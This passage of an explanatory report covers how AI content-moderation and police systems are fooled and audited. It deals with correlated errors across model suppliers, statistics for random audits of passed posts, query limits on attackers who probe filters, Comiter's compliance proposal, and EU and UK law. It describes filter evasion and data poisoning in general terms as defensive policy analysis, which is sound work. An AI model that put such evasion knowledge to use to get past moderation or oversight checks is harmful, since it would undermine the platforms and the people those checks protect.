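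More layers can also remove more lawful speech. A second filter whose errors are independent of the first's can catch violations the first missed, but it can also flag harmless posts the first let through. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, the filter wrongly flagged 99,900 harmless posts. If the platform added an independent filter with the same 1% false-positive rate and removed anything either one flagged, the total would rise to about 199,000. Removing only posts that both flagged would cut the total to about 1,000, but if each filter missed 10% of violations, this approach would miss 19%.

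### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Buying from several suppliers is the obvious answer to the monoculture that worried Comiter, but it may help less than buyers expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that language models gave to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After controlling for accuracy and other shared features, being from the same company raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A platform that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two models that make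 similar mistakes.

These were exam questions, however, and a moderator often has only two answers, "allow" and "block". With two answers, models that misjudge the same post always give the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often they misjudge the same posts. The closest evidence is Jian and colleagues' transfer test, in which a second supplier would have stopped roughly half of the posts that fooled the first.

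Some measures overstate how similar models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and all three models forecast the same events. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline, including how the baseline accounts for differences in question difficulty.

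### Random audits of passed material

Comiter expected successful attacks on filters to go unnoticed, but he proposed periodic manual audits to find them. A platform can have people review a random sample of the posts its filters passed. Most disguised posts fool only software, so a reviewer will usually recognise a violation that the filter missed.

Figures about removed posts can't replace such an audit. Facebook (2021) said that, of the hate speech it removed, it found more than 97% before users reported it, but acknowledged that this rate does not measure what it misses.

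Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen posts that the filter passed and find five violations. The best estimate of the violation rate is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. A different sample could easily have contained three or eight, so the auditors should also give a range:

- At a true rate of about 0.016%, a sample would contain five or more violations only 2.5% of the time.
- At a true rate of about 0.12%, it would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

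The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.016% to 0.12%. If the platform passes about 10 million posts a day, it misses an estimated 5,000 violations daily, though the true number could plausibly be from 1,600 to 12,000. At a minute per post, the audit takes 167 hours.

An audit this small can't reliably detect a new wave of attacks. If the next sample contained ten violations instead of five, the estimate would double, but chance alone would divide the violations at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. Grave but rare material is even harder to detect. If one passed post in a million contained a credible plan for a massacre, the platform would carry about ten a day, and a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including even one. Finding none would show only that the rate was probably below 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000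 such posts a day. Platforms need targeted searches, user reports and specialist investigators to find such material.

Reviewers' mistakes can also outnumber the real violations. In a sample of 10,000 posts with five real violations, reviewers who wrongly label one harmless post in 1,000 as a violation would add about ten false ones. Meta says it may have two people review a sample and a third settle any disagreement. Even so, its estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

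Meta has also said it will use AI to help measure violations. This would make larger samples affordable, but if the measuring model shares weaknesses with the filter, the audit will miss the same disguised posts, so people would still have to check a random part of the sample. An outside advisory group reviewed the company's sampling and labelling methods in 2019, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), but that was long before this change.

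### How this compares with published prevalence

Meta's prevalence figures come from similar sampling, but they measure views rather than posts. In the example, suppose each harmless post has 100 views and each of the five violations has 400. Violations then make up 0.05% of posts but about 0.2% of views, close to Facebook's published figure for violent and graphic content. A platform could also have many violations but low prevalence if almost nobody sees them.

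Prevalence includes views of a post before the platform removed it, so it covers late removals as well as complete misses. It excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit because a sample of 10,000 contains so few of them.

A change in prevalence can also have many causes. Meta says that language models helped reduce nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026, while "real world events" increased violent content. Neither prevalence nor a simple audit separates deliberate evasion from ordinary mistakes. Auditors could learn more by normalising each missed text and running it through the filter again, because if the score rises sharply, somebody probably disguised the text.

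Random audits are less useful to the police. A content reviewer can see that a picture the filter let through breaks the rules, but an officer reviewing a failed face search usually doesn't know who the person was. The police can learn more by testing the software on people whose identities they know.

### The cost of a stricter filter

Reviewers can use the same sampling method on removed posts to measure harm to lawful speech. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in this way. The most recent estimate was about 92% for Instagram, and the figure for Facebook was close to that. Auditing both removed and allowed posts matters because a platform could improve its results on allowed posts by removing almost everything, or its results on removals by removing almost nothing.

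Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% after it began allowing more speech. Some of that drop probably came from removing less content. A useful comparison would apply the same rules before and after the change and report both wrongful removals and missed violations.

### Limits on queries and feedback

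Platforms can make it harder for attackers to practise, leaving them to guess what will work, by limiting submissions, delaying decisions, hiding confidence scores and watching for repeated probing. Comiter gives the example of a user who sends the same image to a content filter 100 times. The user may be an attacker or a developer testing new software, so an automatic ban would sometimes punish the wrong person.

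Limits on a platform do little if attackers can test their attacks elsewhere. An attacker might rent the same commercial moderation service that a website uses, or download the model if it is public.

Withholding feedback also hurts people who need to challenge a mistake. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms to explain why they restricted a user's content and to say whether they used automation. A platform can name the rule and describe the facts without giving the filter's score, which would be more useful to an attacker than to most honest users.

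### Comiter's compliance programme

The Belfer Center report called for "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Before adopting an AI system, an organisation would conduct a "suitability test" to assess the system's value, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by not using it, and whether there are alternatives.

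The results of Comiter's proposed tests would determine how much to rely on AI, from full automation to none. He thought extremist-content filters would pass because people couldn't review so much material without them, but he still wanted human oversight. Regulators would write guidelines for the tests, apply them to systems already in use, and treat an organisation more leniently after an attack if it had made a good-faith effort.

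Organisations would then protect their models and training data as carefully as their passwords and watch for intrusions and probing. They would prepare response plans, for example to have people review more material when a filter fails. They would also keep a map of which systems share data or models, so that if someone corrupted one dataset, such as a hash list that feeds several services, staff would know at once which other systems to check.

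Comiter wanted these duties to be compulsory for government users, companies selling AI to the government, and high-risk private uses, including content filters. The US Justice Department could make compliance a condition of grants to local police. Low-risk users could choose whether to take part.

He acknowledged that secrecy conflicts with fairness checks, which often depend on publishing data and models, and suggested letting a trusted third party audit the system privately. The suitability test is a larger weakness in his proposal, because the organisation that wants to use a system would estimate the system's value and risks. Without an adaptive test or an outside review, the organisation could complete all the paperwork and still have a filter that anyone can fool.

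### What present laws require

No present law combines all of Comiter's duties, but parts of them appear in three laws.

| | Comiter's proposal | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Government users, their suppliers and high-risk private users | For the strictest duties, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Developers and users of listed systems | Services where users share content, and search engines |
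| Deliberate manipulation | The central concern | Part of the yearly risk assessment | Evasion and poisoning, by name | No specific test of resistance |
| Outside checks | Possible private audit | Yearly independent audit | Mostly the developer's own assessment | The regulator can require an expert report |
| Duty to report a fooled system | No general duty | No general duty | Only after a serious incident | No general duty |

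Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider their moderation systems and intentional manipulation of their service, including automated exploitation. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and lists testing and adapting their algorithms among the possible measures. Article 37 requires a yearly audit. Together, these duties come close to Comiter's suitability test, although they do not prescribe adaptive testing or a random audit of posts that moderation let through.

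Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and error rates. YouTube reported its implausibly low recall figure under this rule. Meta moved its voluntary integrity reports from a quarterly to a half-yearly schedule in 2026 to fit the EU timetable, according to its announcement, so outsiders now wait longer for new figures.

Article 15 of the AI Act (2024), the provision closest to Comiter's subject, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation, which Comiter wanted covered.

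The list of high-risk systems includes many police uses, such as searching for an unknown person's face in a database and assessing the reliability of evidence. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators therefore have not yet enforced Article 15 against high-risk systems.

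Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice that recommend measures such as hash matching, which certain services should use to detect child abuse images. A service that follows the relevant measures counts as complying, so it could meet its duty with a matching tool that a skilled attacker can evade. The Act also requires services to consider users' freedom of expression.

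In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Ofcom fined the forum 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer requests for information. Neither of these early penalties was for a filter that someone had fooled. They may still make later cases easier, because regulators can hardly judge a platform's defences if it withholds information from them and from researchers.

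### Who falls outside

A small platform can buy the same moderation service as a large one, but EU law does not require the small platform to carry out a yearly risk assessment or undergo a yearly audit. Britain's law also covers small services, though it requires less of those with fewer resources and lower risks.

Some police tools, such as number-plate readers and gunshot detectors, also don't clearly fit the AI Act's high-risk categories. The Act's list excludes travel-document verification and software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. Passport gates therefore appear to fall outside Article 15, even though morphed photographs are among the best-documented attacks on official face recognition. American police forces don't have to follow the EU or UK laws, but a supplier must meet the AI Act's requirements for covered products it sells in the EU.

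Most civil-society systems also fall outside these legal duties. Wikipedia is an exception because it has enough European readers to face the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. A fact-checker that sorts emailed tips with AI, or an archive that searches war footage, is not a large platform and usually not a high-risk user. The same duties could leave a team of ten without enough time for its work.

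Sharing incident reports would cost such groups less than a yearly audit. Fact-checkers who compared suspicious emails recognised Operation Overload sooner, and platforms or police forces could share descriptions of attacks in the same way. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems covers only serious incidents, such as those involving death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights, so a failed attack or a single missed post would rarely qualify. A voluntary scheme could collect those smaller cases, but it would have to restrict technical details to trusted members so that other attackers could not learn from the reports what had worked.
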